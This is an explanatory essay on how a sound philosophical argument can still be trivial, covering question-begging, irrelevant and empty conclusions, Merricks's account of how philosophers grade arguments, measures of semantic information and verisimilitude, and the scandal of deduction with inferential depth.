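# Judging whether a correct philosophical argument is significant or trivial

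## What can be wrong with an argument that contains no mistake?

In philosophy, an argument is a group of statements in which someone offers some, the premises, as reasons for believing another, the conclusion. An argument is correct if its premises are true and its reasoning supports the conclusion. A correct argument can still be trivial, meaning that it adds little or nothing to what its readers know, can do or should ask. Its conclusion may be something they already knew, or may answer a question they had no reason to ask. The significance of a correct argument is its value to inquiry beyond being correct, and some correct arguments change how a whole field thinks about free will or justice. Philosophers use the word "trivial" freely, but Taliaferro (2010), in *What can make a philosophical theory "trivial"?*, doubted that it has any technical meaning in the discipline.

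Logicians have exact words for most of what makes an argument correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* gives the example of someone who has lost their keys. The keys are in the kitchen or the bedroom; they are not in the kitchen; therefore they are in the bedroom. The last statement is the conclusion and the other two are premises. The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. It would still be valid if the keys were in the garden, but it would have a false premise and a false conclusion.

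A sound argument is valid and has true premises as well. A short one, from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Arguments* (2022), runs: anything that contains water contains hydrogen, the ocean contains water, therefore the ocean contains hydrogen. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, which is why soundness looks like such a good thing to want. ("Correct" is a slightly broader word than "sound". Someone who reasons from poll figures to how one voter probably voted may make no error at all, though the argument is not valid.)

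Ebert, in *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge*, concludes that soundness is necessary for a good argument but not sufficient. His counterexample is the argument: Plato is dead, therefore Plato is dead. The premise is true, and the conclusion cannot be false while the premise is true, since they are the same statement. The argument is therefore sound, but it is worthless as a reason to believe that Plato is dead. It teaches nothing to anyone who already believes the conclusion, and the only support it offers anyone who doubts it is the same claim.

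A sound argument can be useless even when its conclusion differs from its premise, as in "Plato is dead and Aristotle is dead; therefore Plato is dead." This example matters because a defender of soundness could reply that inferring a claim from itself is not an argument at all. Ebert attributes that reply to the philosopher Robert Hoffman, who held in 1971 that a person who does this is merely asserting the claim. The Internet Encyclopedia takes a similar view of "Bill will be at the party, because Bill will be at the party". But Hoffman has to count the Plato example as a real argument, because its premise and conclusion are different statements, and it is no more useful than inferring a claim from itself. Ebert makes the same point with a pair of arithmetical truths. Checking the reasoning and the truth of the premises will therefore not reveal what is wrong with these examples.

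### An argument and its use

Part of the difficulty is that "argument" can mean either a product or an activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) notes that the product can be valid or sound, while an episode of arguing can be heated or can persuade somebody. *In Defense of the Objective Epistemic Approach to Argumentation* (Biro and Siegel, 2006) describes the product as an abstract object made up of propositions, the things that sentences express, with no date or audience. A person uses that argument on some occasion, usually to persuade someone. The same argument can give its hearer knowledge on one occasion and fail to on another.

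One example they discuss, from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, shows how. Ohio is the Buckeye State; Mary lives in Ohio; therefore Mary lives in the Buckeye State. A listener who knows where Mary lives but has never heard the nickname learns something from this argument, while one who denies that Ohio is the Buckeye State gets no reason to accept the conclusion and will first want evidence about the nickname. The propositions, their truth and the validity of the inference are the same in both conversations.

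People also use arguments for purposes other than persuasion. They may want to explore a hypothesis they do not yet believe, or to see what follows from what. LibreTexts' *Begging the Question* gives the example of someone working out how much money this week's spending will leave for food. Nobody learns anything about Plato from the Plato argument, but Ebert uses it effectively to show that soundness is not enough. Most of the faults that make a correct argument trivial depend on how the argument is used, so someone who inspects only the propositions will miss them. There are exceptions. Sanford (1972), in *Begging the Question*, allowed that an argument that merely repeats its premise as its conclusion is defective in all circumstances, while holding that the charge of begging the question usually concerns the beliefs of the person being addressed.

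### Four ways to be correct and useless

The conclusion may rule out too little. A forecaster who concludes from pressure readings that tomorrow it will either rain or not rain has made no mistake, but the same conclusion would follow from any other evidence. Philosophical conclusions are rarely this empty. A paper might carefully argue that the mind and the body are somehow connected, which at least rules out a mind that has no connection with a body. But Descartes, who thought mind and body were separate substances that act on each other, would agree, and so would a materialist who thinks the mind is the brain, so the paper wouldn't help a reader choose between their views.

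A different fault appears when the conclusion says plenty but the argument cannot move anyone who doubts it. LibreTexts has an everyday case. Someone is unsure who was president of the United States in 1922, and a friend argues that it was Warren G. Harding because it was Warren G. Harding. The argument is sound and the doubt stays where it was. Philosophers call this begging the question: relying on a premise that the audience could accept only by already accepting the conclusion. (They disagree about how to make that definition exact.)

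In *Judging Theistic Arguments*, Oppy gives a philosophical example whose problem is harder to spot: "If 2+2=4, then God exists; 2+2=4; therefore God exists." In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its second half is true, so if God does exist, both premises are true and the argument is sound. Yet a doubter has no reason to accept the "if" statement without a reason to believe in God. Oppy allows one exception. Somebody might learn the "if" statement from a reliable informant without hearing anything else about God, and the argument would then work on that person. But almost any non-circular argument can work on somebody in circumstances that special.

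A more respectable pair of arguments has the same defect. Some philosophers conceive of God as a being who, if he exists in any possible world (any complete way things could have been), exists in all of them. Given that conception and a standard logic of possibility known as S5, "God exists" follows from "it is possible that God exists", and "God does not exist" follows from "it is possible that God does not exist". Oppy, in *Pruss, Motivational Centrality, and Probabilities Attached to Possibility Premises*, points out that the two arguments on their own do nothing to decide between theism, atheism and agnosticism. On these assumptions God exists either in every possible world or in none, so one of the two arguments must be sound. Everyone in the debate can know this, but nobody can use the sound argument, because they can identify it only by first settling whether God exists by other means.

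An argument can also prove something worth knowing without advancing the dispute it was meant to settle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, one person claims that Calgary is the fastest-growing city in Canada, and a sound argument that it is not the biggest does not address that claim. The traditional name for this fault is ignoratio elenchi, proving a conclusion other than the one at issue. The same fault occurs in philosophy when a sceptic asks whether anyone knows that there is a world outside the mind, and someone replies, correctly, that human beings could not get through a day without believing in one. This may be an important truth about human beings, but the sceptic asked about knowledge and had never denied that people hold the belief.

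Finally, the question may not be worth settling. Someone could count the blades of grass on a particular lawn and prove the total. The philosophical equivalent might be a paper that invents a relation called "co-owning a thought", defines it in five clauses, and proves from the definition that two people can co-own a thought but three cannot. The proof doesn't matter if the relation has no importance outside the paper. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has complained that much professional philosophy goes into pointless puzzles like this.

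An argument can have any one of these failures without the others, because each depends on something different. How informative a conclusion is depends on which possibilities it rules out. Whether an argument can persuade a doubter depends on how its premises relate to what the doubter already accepts. Whether the conclusion is relevant depends on the question under discussion, and whether that question is worth answering depends on what else people want to find out or do.

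The lawn count has only one fault, which is that nobody needs the result. Its conclusion rules out every number but one, it would convince a doubter, and it gives exactly the total the counter set out to find. The argument from 2+2=4 directly answers a question that matters greatly to many people, and its conclusion could hardly be more informative, but it would not convince a doubter. Taliaferro makes a similar observation about circularity. Some famous arguments that critics have called circular, including Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", are still philosophically interesting. A person whose only reason for a view is that the American philosopher W. V. Quine held it may not be arguing in a circle, but has come close to offering nothing of interest.

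These faults are not entirely separate. In the extreme case, a conclusion has so little content that it rules out nothing, which also makes it irrelevant to a dispute about which possibility is the actual one. But fixing one fault generally leaves the others in place. For example, a better definition of "co-owning a thought" would not make the relation matter.

### How philosophers grade arguments

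Soundness also seems to play a surprisingly small part in how philosophers mark essays, referee papers and hire colleagues. Merricks (2022), in *Progress and Pluralism in Philosophy*, illustrates their practice with an invented academic discipline, "Argument", whose members only build the sort of arguments that philosophers build. A teacher of Argument may ask students to argue for utilitarianism (the view that right actions are those that maximise overall happiness) and then attack one of the argument's premises, but may not mark them down for thinking utilitarianism true or false. A referee may reject a paper because its conclusion does not follow, but not because the conclusion or a substantive philosophical premise is false. Merricks holds that philosophy has the same norms.

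Philosophers earn credit for how they make their case. The premises should entail the conclusion without presupposing it, and there should be a good deal of what Merricks calls "epistemic distance" between them. A researcher's arguments should support one another and cover a topic thoroughly. They should also be interesting, which requires that their premises be "motivated", meaning that enough people in the discipline believe them or the literature contains interesting arguments for them. Other things being equal, an argument is more interesting the more philosophically important its conclusion is. None of these qualities is the same as truth, since a premise and its denial can both be motivated, and a conclusion and its denial can both be important, but they cannot both be true.

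Merricks thinks these norms exist because philosophical methods cannot by themselves reveal whether most substantive philosophical claims are true. On this view, the methods can provide a kind of understanding, a grasp of what a claim follows from and what follows from it. Merricks rejects the more obvious explanation, that philosophers disagree about nearly everything and so nobody is in a position to grade anyone else's conclusions. Almost everyone agrees that oysters are not persons, yet Merricks thinks it would still be improper to take marks off a philosophy student who ticked "true" beside "oysters are persons".

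Merricks's best evidence is David Lewis, perhaps the most admired metaphysician of the last century among English-speaking philosophers. Much of Lewis's work relies on a theory of possible worlds that almost everyone thinks is false, and philosophers admire that work too. So soundness is neither sufficient nor necessary for an argument to have worth: the argument about Plato is sound but worthless, and philosophers prize many of Lewis's arguments even though they are probably unsound. This fits the familiar habit, also recorded on AskPhilosophers, of calling an argument clever but completely wrong.

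Peter van Inwagen would grade arguments differently. He counts a philosophical argument as successful only if someone could use it to convert an audience of ideal agnostics in an ideal debate. *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* (2017) defends this standard against critics who find the idea of such agnostics incoherent. Merricks replies that a standard is misleading if no argument for a substantive philosophical claim meets it, because philosophers learn so much from building such arguments. That seems right about the value of arguments, though van Inwagen could fairly answer that he was defining success, not value.

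Merricks's account has two weaknesses as a guide to significance. It rests on one philosopher's sense of how the profession behaves, without a survey of what referees do. More seriously, it leaves "important" undefined. Its rule against presupposing the conclusion excludes arguments that beg the question, but the account relies almost entirely on the word "important" to exclude empty conclusions and pointless questions.

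Whether "enough" people in a discipline believe a premise depends on the group and the date, so an argument's significance may depend on its audience, its time and the purpose it serves, as the four failures already suggested. Philosophy Talk's *What Is Good Philosophy?* gives two examples. David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* was ignored when it was published but is now among the most celebrated books in Western philosophy, and Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* would have been received differently in fourteenth-century Paris. The essay grants that a philosopher can argue impeccably and still produce something "utterly vapid", and it concludes that deciding what is good philosophy is often subjective.

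That last step does not follow from the history. A judgement can be relative to an audience without being a matter of taste. Whether a given listener will learn anything from the Ohio argument depends on what that listener already knows, and a third person can be right or wrong about it. Oppy says much the same of the argument from 2+2=4. Whether it convinces someone depends on what that person believes, but any first-year student can accurately judge that it will convince almost nobody. Biro and Siegel go further and argue that, even on a particular occasion, whether an argument begs the question depends on the evidence available for its premises, not on what the people present believe.

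These are easy cases, and importance may well be different. We can test whether judgements of significance are subjective. If they are only matters of taste, informed readers judging for the same audience and purpose should still disagree widely, and they should do no better than chance at identifying the work that proves useful in later inquiry.

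## Can we measure how much a conclusion says?

A conclusion that rules out too little ought to be the easiest kind of trivial conclusion to detect, because we could count the possibilities it excludes. For example, a forecast that it will either rain or not rain tomorrow excludes no possible weather. If we could measure how much a conclusion excludes, anyone could score it without asking for opinions, and at least one part of significance would not be a matter of taste.

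### Content and improbability

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a claim says more the more it forbids. For example, the claim that all planets move in circles says more than the claim that all planets move in ellipses. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so any orbit that refutes the ellipse claim also refutes the circle claim, and some orbits refute only the circle claim. The circle claim is also easier to refute, since four observed positions of a planet can be enough, while the ellipse claim needs at least six. The astronomer Johannes Kepler started with circles and found that they did not fit the observations. Popper thought this clear failure helped Kepler reach the right answer.

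The more a claim forbids, the less likely it is to be true. "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" forbids everything that "It will rain on Friday" forbids, and a wet Saturday too, so it has more content and a lower probability. Popper concluded that someone who wants to learn more about the world cannot also want theories that are as probable as possible, because the most probable statements have no content. Many people found this paradoxical. He thought scientists should want bold claims that survive attempts to refute them. He even thought that, in natural science, the improbability of a new answer compared with the best earlier one roughly measures the problem's significance.

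This way of comparing claims needs no numbers, but it works only when one claim forbids everything that the other does. It cannot rank "It will rain on Friday" against "It will be fine on Saturday", since each forbids something that the other allows. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, got round this by giving every statement in a simple artificial language a probability. Their pr(A) is the logical probability of a statement A: roughly, the share of all possible cases in which A is true, before anyone has looked at any evidence. They used it to define two measures of content:

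cont(A) = 1 − pr(A)

inf(A) = −log₂ pr(A)

The first measure is the share of cases that A excludes. The second is the number of times A halves the possibilities, counted in bits. D'Alfonso (2011), in *On Quantifying Semantic Information*, illustrates both with three independent facts about the weather, which are whether it will be hot, whether it will rain and whether it will be windy. The example treats the eight possible cases as equally likely.

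| Statement | Cases in which it is true | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 3 |
| Hot and rainy | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Hot | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hot or windy | 6 of 8 | 0.25 | about 0.415 |
| Hot or not hot | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and not hot | 0 of 8 | 1 | infinite |

The scores look sensible until the last row.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel needed two measures because each has an odd feature. By cont, someone who learns the three facts one after another gets 0.5 from the first, 0.25 from the second and only 0.125 from the third, although the facts are independent. By inf, each fact is worth one bit. But suppose a suspect lives in one of 64 houses, and two witnesses each narrow it down to 32, with only one house on both lists. By inf, each witness supplies one bit, but together they supply six. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's own example uses properties instead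 of houses. They concluded that ordinary intuitions about amounts of information conflict, and that there are at least two things to measure.

The table weights all cases equally for convenience, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel point out that someone who did so could learn nothing about the future from experience. For example, ten windy days would not make an eleventh any more probable. Popper thought that any numerical scale of content must be partly arbitrary. But the most important result for arguments does not depend on the choice of weights.

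### Why a valid argument never adds content

The cases that make all the premises of a valid argument true are some or all of the cases that make its conclusion true, so their total probability cannot be higher. If P is the conjunction of the premises and C is the conclusion, then

pr(P) ≤ pr(C), and so cont(C) ≤ cont(P) and inf(C) ≤ inf(P).

Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality, and so does taking −log₂ of both sides. The conclusion therefore has at most as much content as the premises taken together.

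The argument about the lost keys had the form "one or the other; not the first; therefore the second". A weather argument can take the same form: it will be hot or rainy; it will not be hot; therefore it will be rainy. Together the premises leave two of the eight cases open, which gives a cont of 0.75 and an inf of 2. The conclusion leaves four cases open, which gives a cont of 0.5 and an inf of 1. The conclusion omits the information that it will not be hot.

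The limit applies only to the premises taken together. A conclusion can have far more content than any single premise. In the example of the two witnesses, neither knows which house the suspect lives in, but it follows from their statements together.

This theorem is already bad news for anyone who hoped to grade arguments by content. The valid arguments that lose nothing are those whose conclusion is equivalent to their premises, and "Plato is dead, therefore Plato is dead" is one of them. Useful arguments often discard most of what their premises contain. (How a valid deduction can still teach somebody something is a puzzle of its own.)

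### High scores for the wrong things

Carnap and Bar-Hillel did not offer their measures as a test of significance. They wrote that they were not concerned with whether the information in a sentence was true or "scientifically valuable". A conclusion with a higher score is not necessarily more important, although Popper did connect content with significance.

The best-known difficulty appears in the last row of the table, where a contradiction gets the highest possible score because it excludes every case. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this and remarked that such a sentence is "too informative to be true". Floridi, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, named it the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox, since it gives "A triangle has four sides" more content than "The earth has only one moon". The paradox matters less for judging correct arguments than for a general theory of information,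 because no correct argument has a contradiction as its conclusion. Checking for errors first therefore avoids this difficulty, but others remain.

One problem is that a random list of facts can outscore a law. Suppose the law is that it rains on every windy day, and it covers ten days. On each day the law excludes one combination out of four, wind without rain, so it scores about 0.415 bits a day, or 4.15 bits in all. A list of five unconnected facts, such as that the first day was windy and the second was dry, scores 5 bits. Its cont is also higher, at about 0.97 against 0.94. Yet only the law connects wind with rain. A law about more days needs a longer list to beat it, and no finite list will beat a law about infinitely many days. But on this way of counting, every law about infinitely many days has a probability of zero, as Popper himself insisted, so all such laws get the same maximum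 score, whether they are deep or dull.

Irrelevant additions also raise the score. "Free will is compatible with determinism, and the Danube is longer than the Rhine" has more content than its first half alone, unless the first half entails the second. The obvious fix is to count only the possibilities that matter to the question. If someone has asked only whether it will rain, "hot and rainy" excludes one answer out of two, exactly as "rainy" does, so the extra word adds nothing to the score. Popper did something similar in later work when he related content to the problem under discussion. This seems right, but somebody now has to choose the question before the counting starts, and a precise answer to a pointless question, such as how many blades of grass are on a lawn, can score as well as any other.

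The measure's worst problem for philosophy is that every necessary truth scores zero, because it excludes no possible case. Carnap and Bar-Hillel give "17 × 19 = 323" as an example. Many philosophical theses are also necessary if they are true, such as the thesis that knowledge requires more than true belief. The thesis that God exists is another, if God exists either in every possible world or in none. In that case, whichever side of the debate is right has a thesis with no content, and the other side's thesis has the maximum content.

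A defender could count every case that formal logic allows, including those that are impossible for other reasons. "God exists" would then exclude something. But so would "all brothers are male", which would score as well as "all ravens are black", because formal logic alone does not connect the words "brother" and "male".

Carnap and Bar-Hillel had a better answer, which was that their scores measure how much information a sentence would give an ideal receiver, who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics. They accepted that, in another good sense of "amount of information", the same sentence might give some people a great deal, and they left that sense for a future theory. Zero is probably the right score for their ideal receiver, but it is a poor guide to how much an ordinary reader of philosophy could learn.

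### Requiring truth

Floridi tried to remove the paradox by building truth into the measure. On this view, false information is no more a kind of information than a false policeman is a kind of policeman. Floridi gives each statement a discrepancy, d, which is its distance from the actual situation on a scale from −1 to 1:

- The complete and exact truth has d = 0.
- Any other true statement has a d equal to the share of possible cases in which it is true, so a tautology has d = 1.
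- A false statement that joins several simple claims with "and" has a negative d, whose size is the proportion of those claims that are false.
- A contradiction has d = −1.

The informativeness of a statement is then 1 − d². Suppose it will in fact be hot, rainy and windy. "Hot and rainy" is true in a quarter of the cases, so its d is 0.25 and its informativeness is about 0.94. "Hot, rainy and not windy" makes one false claim out of three, so its d is −1/3 and its informativeness is about 0.89. Tautologies and contradictions both get zero, as intended.

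For true statements, though, the repair changes very little. Except for the complete truth, a true statement's d is the share of cases in which it is true. With equal weights, its informativeness is therefore 1 − pr², which gives the same ranking as cont. A sound argument has a true conclusion, so all the difficulties except the contradiction remain. The list of facts still scores higher than the law, adding the fact about the Danube still raises the score, and necessary truths still score zero.

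The theory has internal problems too. Cevolani (2011), in *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information*, points out that Floridi has to stipulate some of the most important values. In the weather example, the rule for true statements would give the complete truth a d of 1/8, not 0. Most false statements also come out as informative, although Floridi starts from the idea that information must be true. The false statement "hot, rainy and not windy" scores higher than the true statement "hot", which gets 0.75.

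D'Alfonso traces a similar oddity to the use of separate measures for true and false statements. If A, B, C and D are all true, the true statement "A and B, or B and C, or C and D" scores 0.75, and so does "A and B, but neither C nor D", which is half wrong. The rule also gives no clear score to the many false statements that are not simple strings of claims joined by "and".

In *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, Coghill (2025) argues that Floridi did not even remove the paradox. "Hot and not hot" contains one true claim and one false one, so by the rule for false statements its d is −0.5 and it scores 0.75. "Not hot, not rainy and not windy" describes possible weather but gets a d of −1, which Floridi meant to reserve for contradictions. Floridi could answer the first point by stipulating that contradictions get −1, but Cevolani complains about that sort of stipulation.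 The second point is harder to answer, because assigning −1 to a possible situation breaks one of Floridi's own conditions for an adequate measure.

Coghill's alternative puts truth and falsity on two perpendicular axes instead of at opposite ends of one line. A statement has a distance dT along the first axis and dF along the second. Its informativeness is the height of the point above them on a sphere of radius 1, which is √(1 − dT² − dF²). Coghill then squares these quantities, by analogy with how quantum theory turns amplitudes into probabilities, so that informativeness, misinformation and lack of information add up to 1. Tautologies and contradictions both score zero. But a statement and its negation always get the same score. Suppose it will be hot, rainy and windy. The statement that it will be all three is the complete truth and scores 1, but its negation also scores 1, even though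 it is false and excludes only one of the eight possible cases.

Coghill defends this result with the puzzle of two doors and two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. Someone who knows which guard is the liar can learn the right door from either, by doing the opposite of what the liar advises. But this works only because the person already knows that the liar's answer is false. The score seems to measure what a person would gain by finding out whether a statement is true, rather than how much the statement says.

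### Nearness to the truth

Popper combined truth with content in the idea of verisimilitude, or nearness to the whole truth. In the 1960s he proposed that one theory is nearer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences and no more false ones, or fewer false consequences and no fewer true ones. As Cevolani recounts, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved in 1974 that, on this definition, a false theory can never be nearer to the truth than another theory.

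For example, suppose again that it will be hot, rainy and windy, and start from the false theory "not windy". Adding a truth gives "hot and not windy", which has the new true consequence that it will be hot. But it also has a new false consequence, the whole conjunction. For a similar reason, removing a false consequence from a false theory always removes a true one too.

Later theories compare possible cases directly. The distance between two cases is the proportion of basic facts on which they differ, and a statement is near the truth if the cases it allows are near the actual one. A simple version, which Cevolani takes from the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto, averages the distances of the nearest and furthest cases that the statement allows, and subtracts the result from 1. These are the scores if it will in fact be hot, rainy and windy:

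| Statement | True? | cont | Floridi's measure | Verisimilitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | Yes | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| Hot and rainy | Yes | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Hot | Yes | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hot, rainy and not windy | No | 0.875 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Hot or not hot | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Not hot | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Not hot, not rainy and not windy | No | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

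Verisimilitude measures how close a claim is to the whole truth, so a false claim can still score well. "Hot, rainy and not windy" is false but scores higher than a tautology. "Not hot" scores higher than a description that is wrong on every point, whereas Floridi's measure gives both zero. Closeness to the truth may partly explain why philosophers can admire a theory like David Lewis's while thinking it false. But nobody can calculate the score without already knowing the whole truth, and Popper accepted that we can only guess which of two theories is nearer to it.

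Cevolani advises analysing truth and information as independent concepts and defining mixtures of the two afterwards. This seems sensible for judging arguments. We can check an argument for errors, then ask separately how much its conclusion rules out.

### The price of a hedge

Content is still worth checking when a conclusion is about how the world happens to be. A score near zero means the conclusion excludes almost nothing, so we learn almost nothing from it about how things are. A high score is less revealing, because the conclusion may be worthless for other reasons.

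Carnap and Bar-Hillel calculated how quickly a statement loses content as alternatives are added. The statement that at least one of two independent yes-or-no claims is true carries about 0.4 bits of information. With three claims the figure falls to 0.19, with five to 0.05, and with ten to 0.0014. Each extra "or" roughly halves the remaining content. Philosophers seldom list ten alternatives, but a phrase such as "in some sense" can have the same effect, since the author can retreat to whichever sense turns out to be true.

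A claim that no observation could refute need not be empty in this way. Popper thought that determinism, the thesis that the present state of the world fixes its whole future, was such a claim. But determinism excludes the possibility of two different futures following from the same present. He held that people could still criticise such a theory rationally by asking whether it solves the problem it was meant to solve, and whether a rival solves it better.

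Suppose an author claims that "everyone, in some sense, acts out of self-interest," and a critic mentions a woman who gives money anonymously to strangers. The author replies that she must enjoy giving it. If the critic says that she does not, the author can reply that she gave the money because she wanted to, and that doing what one wants is a kind of self-interest. Every deliberate action then counts as self-interested, and the claim excludes no behaviour. The claim "People help strangers only when they expect money, praise or relief from guilt" may well be false, but it has more content, because a single donor who expects none of those things would refute it.

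## How can a valid deduction tell anyone something new?

People can learn from a valid argument even when they already know its premises. This is puzzling because the conclusion excludes no possibility that the premises leave open, so it seems there should be nothing left to learn. The printed digits of a sudoku and the rules of the game leave only one solution, but finding it can take an hour. Mathematicians can spend years proving a theorem that follows from axioms they accepted as students.

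Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel stated the problem as a paradox in their 1934 logic textbook. An inference is valid only if its conclusion is contained in the premises, and useful only if its conclusion differs from them. But a conclusion contained in the premises cannot be new, so no inference is both valid and useful. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka later called this the "scandal of deduction", because C. D. Broad had described the unsolved problems of induction as a scandal of philosophy.

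### Is the novelty only in the mind?

The logical empiricists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, accepted that deduction gives no information. D'Agostino explains in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) that this let them treat logic and mathematics as certain without admitting any knowledge of the world that did not come from experience. Carl Hempel, who shared their outlook, gave the example of inferring "this figure is a triangle" from "this figure is a right triangle". He thought Pythagoras's theorem was related to the axioms of geometry in the same way. In his view, the theorem could be "psychologically new" to someone who had not noticed that the axioms implied it, but it added nothing objective.

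Hintikka objected that Hempel's view would make mathematics a kind of therapy for people whose mental blocks prevent them from seeing what is in front of them. But Hempel could accept that people have limited minds and that proofs help them.

Sagüillo (2014), in *Hintikka on Information and Deduction*, defends a gentler version of Hempel's answer, with the slogan that "propositions imply and people infer". Whether premises contain a conclusion is an objective fact, separate from whether anyone knows it. A deduction gives us that knowledge. On this view, Cohen and Nagel's paradox comes from confusing the fact with our knowledge of it.

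This distinction seems right and is enough to resolve the paradox. But it does not explain why nobody learns anything from the inference about the triangle, while Pythagoras's theorem needs a proof. To explain that, we need some way of grading inferences.

### Hintikka's two kinds of information

Hintikka tried to grade valid deductions without appealing to psychology. He started from Alonzo Church and Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every argument in the standard logic of "all" and "some", whether it is valid. If a statement's information is what it excludes, then no such procedure can always determine how much information we have. Hintikka thought this measure of information was close to absurd, because one purpose of the concept is to let us review what we know.

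His solution was to distinguish depth information from surface information. Hintikka (2005), in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, explains that a statement does not always show which possibilities it excludes. Some that it seems to leave open are "merely apparent", and we can discard them only by making inferences. Depth information counts only the real possibilities. It is the same as Carnap and Bar-Hillel's content, and deduction never increases it. Surface information also takes the apparent possibilities into account, so it can grow when an inference shows that one of them is impossible.

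D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil (2021), in the collection *Assertion and Proof*, illustrate the idea with coloured arrows between points. There are three premises:

- Wherever a red arrow joins two points, a path of two green arrows also joins them, through a third point.
- Wherever a green arrow joins two points, a path of two blue arrows also joins them, through a third point.
- If a blue arrow leads from a coloured point, the point it leads to is coloured too.

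The premises rule out a red arrow from a coloured point to an uncoloured one, though not obviously. Suppose a red arrow runs from *a* to *b*, and *a* is coloured. By the first premise, there is a point *c* between them, with green arrows from *a* to *c* and from *c* to *b*. By the second, there is a point *d* between *a* and *c* and a point *e* between *c* and *b*, with blue arrows from *a* to *d*, *d* to *c*, *c* to *e* and *e* to *b*. The colour spreads along these blue arrows, so *b* is coloured too.

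The proof requires reasoning about five points at once, although each premise mentions at most three and the conclusion only two. Hintikka counts an inference as informative when it has to introduce new individuals, as this one does with *d* and *e*.

Many informative inferences introduce no new individuals, which is a problem for Hintikka's account. He accepted that every inference in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", gives no information at all, because propositional logic does have a mechanical procedure for testing inferences. Anyone can list every combination of truth and falsity for the simple sentences in an argument and check that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. But the list doubles in length with each new sentence. With 100 simple sentences it has about 10³⁰ lines, and a computer checking a billion lines a second would need about 40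 trillion years. Other methods are often much faster, but most computer scientists believe that no method is fast in every case. Sudoku is a problem in propositional logic, so on Hintikka's account its solution gives no information to someone who has the printed digits.

### Information we hold and information we suppose

In *The enduring scandal of deduction*, D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) look for the novelty within propositional logic. They ask whether a reasoner can reach the conclusion using only information they already have, or must suppose something extra along the way.

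They begin by changing what it takes to understand a word such as "or". The usual definition says that "p or q" is true if and only if at least one of its halves is true. That is a good account of truth but a poor account of information. Someone can know that the lost keys are in the kitchen or the bedroom without knowing which. D'Agostino and Floridi therefore explain the logical words by rules that take a reasoner from information already held to further information. These are some of them:

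| Information held | What follows directly |
|---|---|
| "p or q" is true, and p is false | q is true |
| "If p then q" is true, and p is true | q is true |
| "If p then q" is true, and q is false | p is false |
| "p and q" is false, and p is true | q is false |
| p is true | "p or q" is true |

The argument about the keys has the form "p or q; not p; so q". A reasoner who holds both premises can reach q by applying the first rule once, without supposing anything, so the inference has depth 0. Anyone who accepted the premises but marked q as false would show that they did not understand "or". D'Agostino and Floridi regard depth-0 inferences as the truly uninformative ones.

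A familiar argument about free will goes like this. Our choices result either from earlier causes or from chance. If they result from earlier causes, they are not up to us. If they result from chance, they are not up to us either. So they are not up to us. The argument has the form "p or q; if p then r; if q then r; so r".

None of the rules gets this argument moving. To use "p or q" we would need to know that one half is false, and to use either "if" statement we would need to know that its first half is true or its second half false. The premises tell us none of these things. (The last rule in the table always applies, but it only builds longer sentences, and D'Agostino and Floridi prove that such detours do not help here.) So we have to suppose something:

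1. Suppose that p is true. Then r is true, by "if p then r".
2. Suppose instead that p is false. Then q is true, by "p or q", and so r is true, by "if q then r".
3. We get r either way, so r is true, and we can drop both suppositions.

D'Agostino and Floridi call what we suppose in the first two steps "virtual information". The premises do not contain the information that p is true or that it is false. We use each supposition for a while and then give it up, which logicians call discharging an assumption. The term "virtual" comes from physics, where virtual particles appear in pairs and quickly vanish. Since the conclusion needs one round of suppositions, the inference has depth 1.

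### Counting the nesting

Inferential depth is the smallest number of layers of supposition that an inference needs. More exactly, a conclusion follows at depth 0 if it can be derived from the premises using only the direct rules. It follows at depth *k* if there is a derivation in which each new line follows at depth *k* − 1 both when we suppose that some simple sentence is true and when we suppose that it is false. Two suppositions count as one layer if the first is dropped before the second begins, and as two layers if the second is made inside the first.

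Here is an inference with a depth of 2. An alarm has two switches. If both are up, it rings; if only the first is up, it rings; if only the second is up, it rings; if neither is up, it rings. So it rings. Supposing that the first switch is up does not settle which premise applies, so we must also make a supposition about the second switch while still supposing that the first is up.

Every valid inference in propositional logic has some finite depth, because we could always make a supposition about each simple sentence in turn. But no single depth is enough for all valid inferences. D'Agostino and Floridi show that each extra layer of suppositions makes new inferences possible.

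They also state that, for any fixed depth *k*, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a conclusion follows at that depth. If *n* is the total length of the premises and conclusion, the time grows no faster than *n* to the power 2*k* + 2. Doubling the length of an argument therefore multiplies this upper limit by 4 at depth 0, 16 at depth 1 and 64 at depth 2. If there is no cap on depth, the limit grows exponentially.

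D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil have since extended the approach to arguments with "all" and "some" by combining it with Hintikka's idea about new individuals. At each fixed depth, a procedure can again decide whether a conclusion follows.

### Why our own beliefs can surprise us

This account deals well with the problem of logical omniscience. In the standard logic of knowledge, anyone who knows some premises also knows everything that follows from them, which is absurd. D'Agostino gives the example of a bet on a hard sudoku. You win one euro if you correctly name the digit in a certain cell, and lose a million if you get it wrong. If you already had all the information that follows from the printed digits, refusing the bet would be irrational. But refusing is sensible for a real person with little time, because the digit follows only at a depth that the person may not be able to reach.

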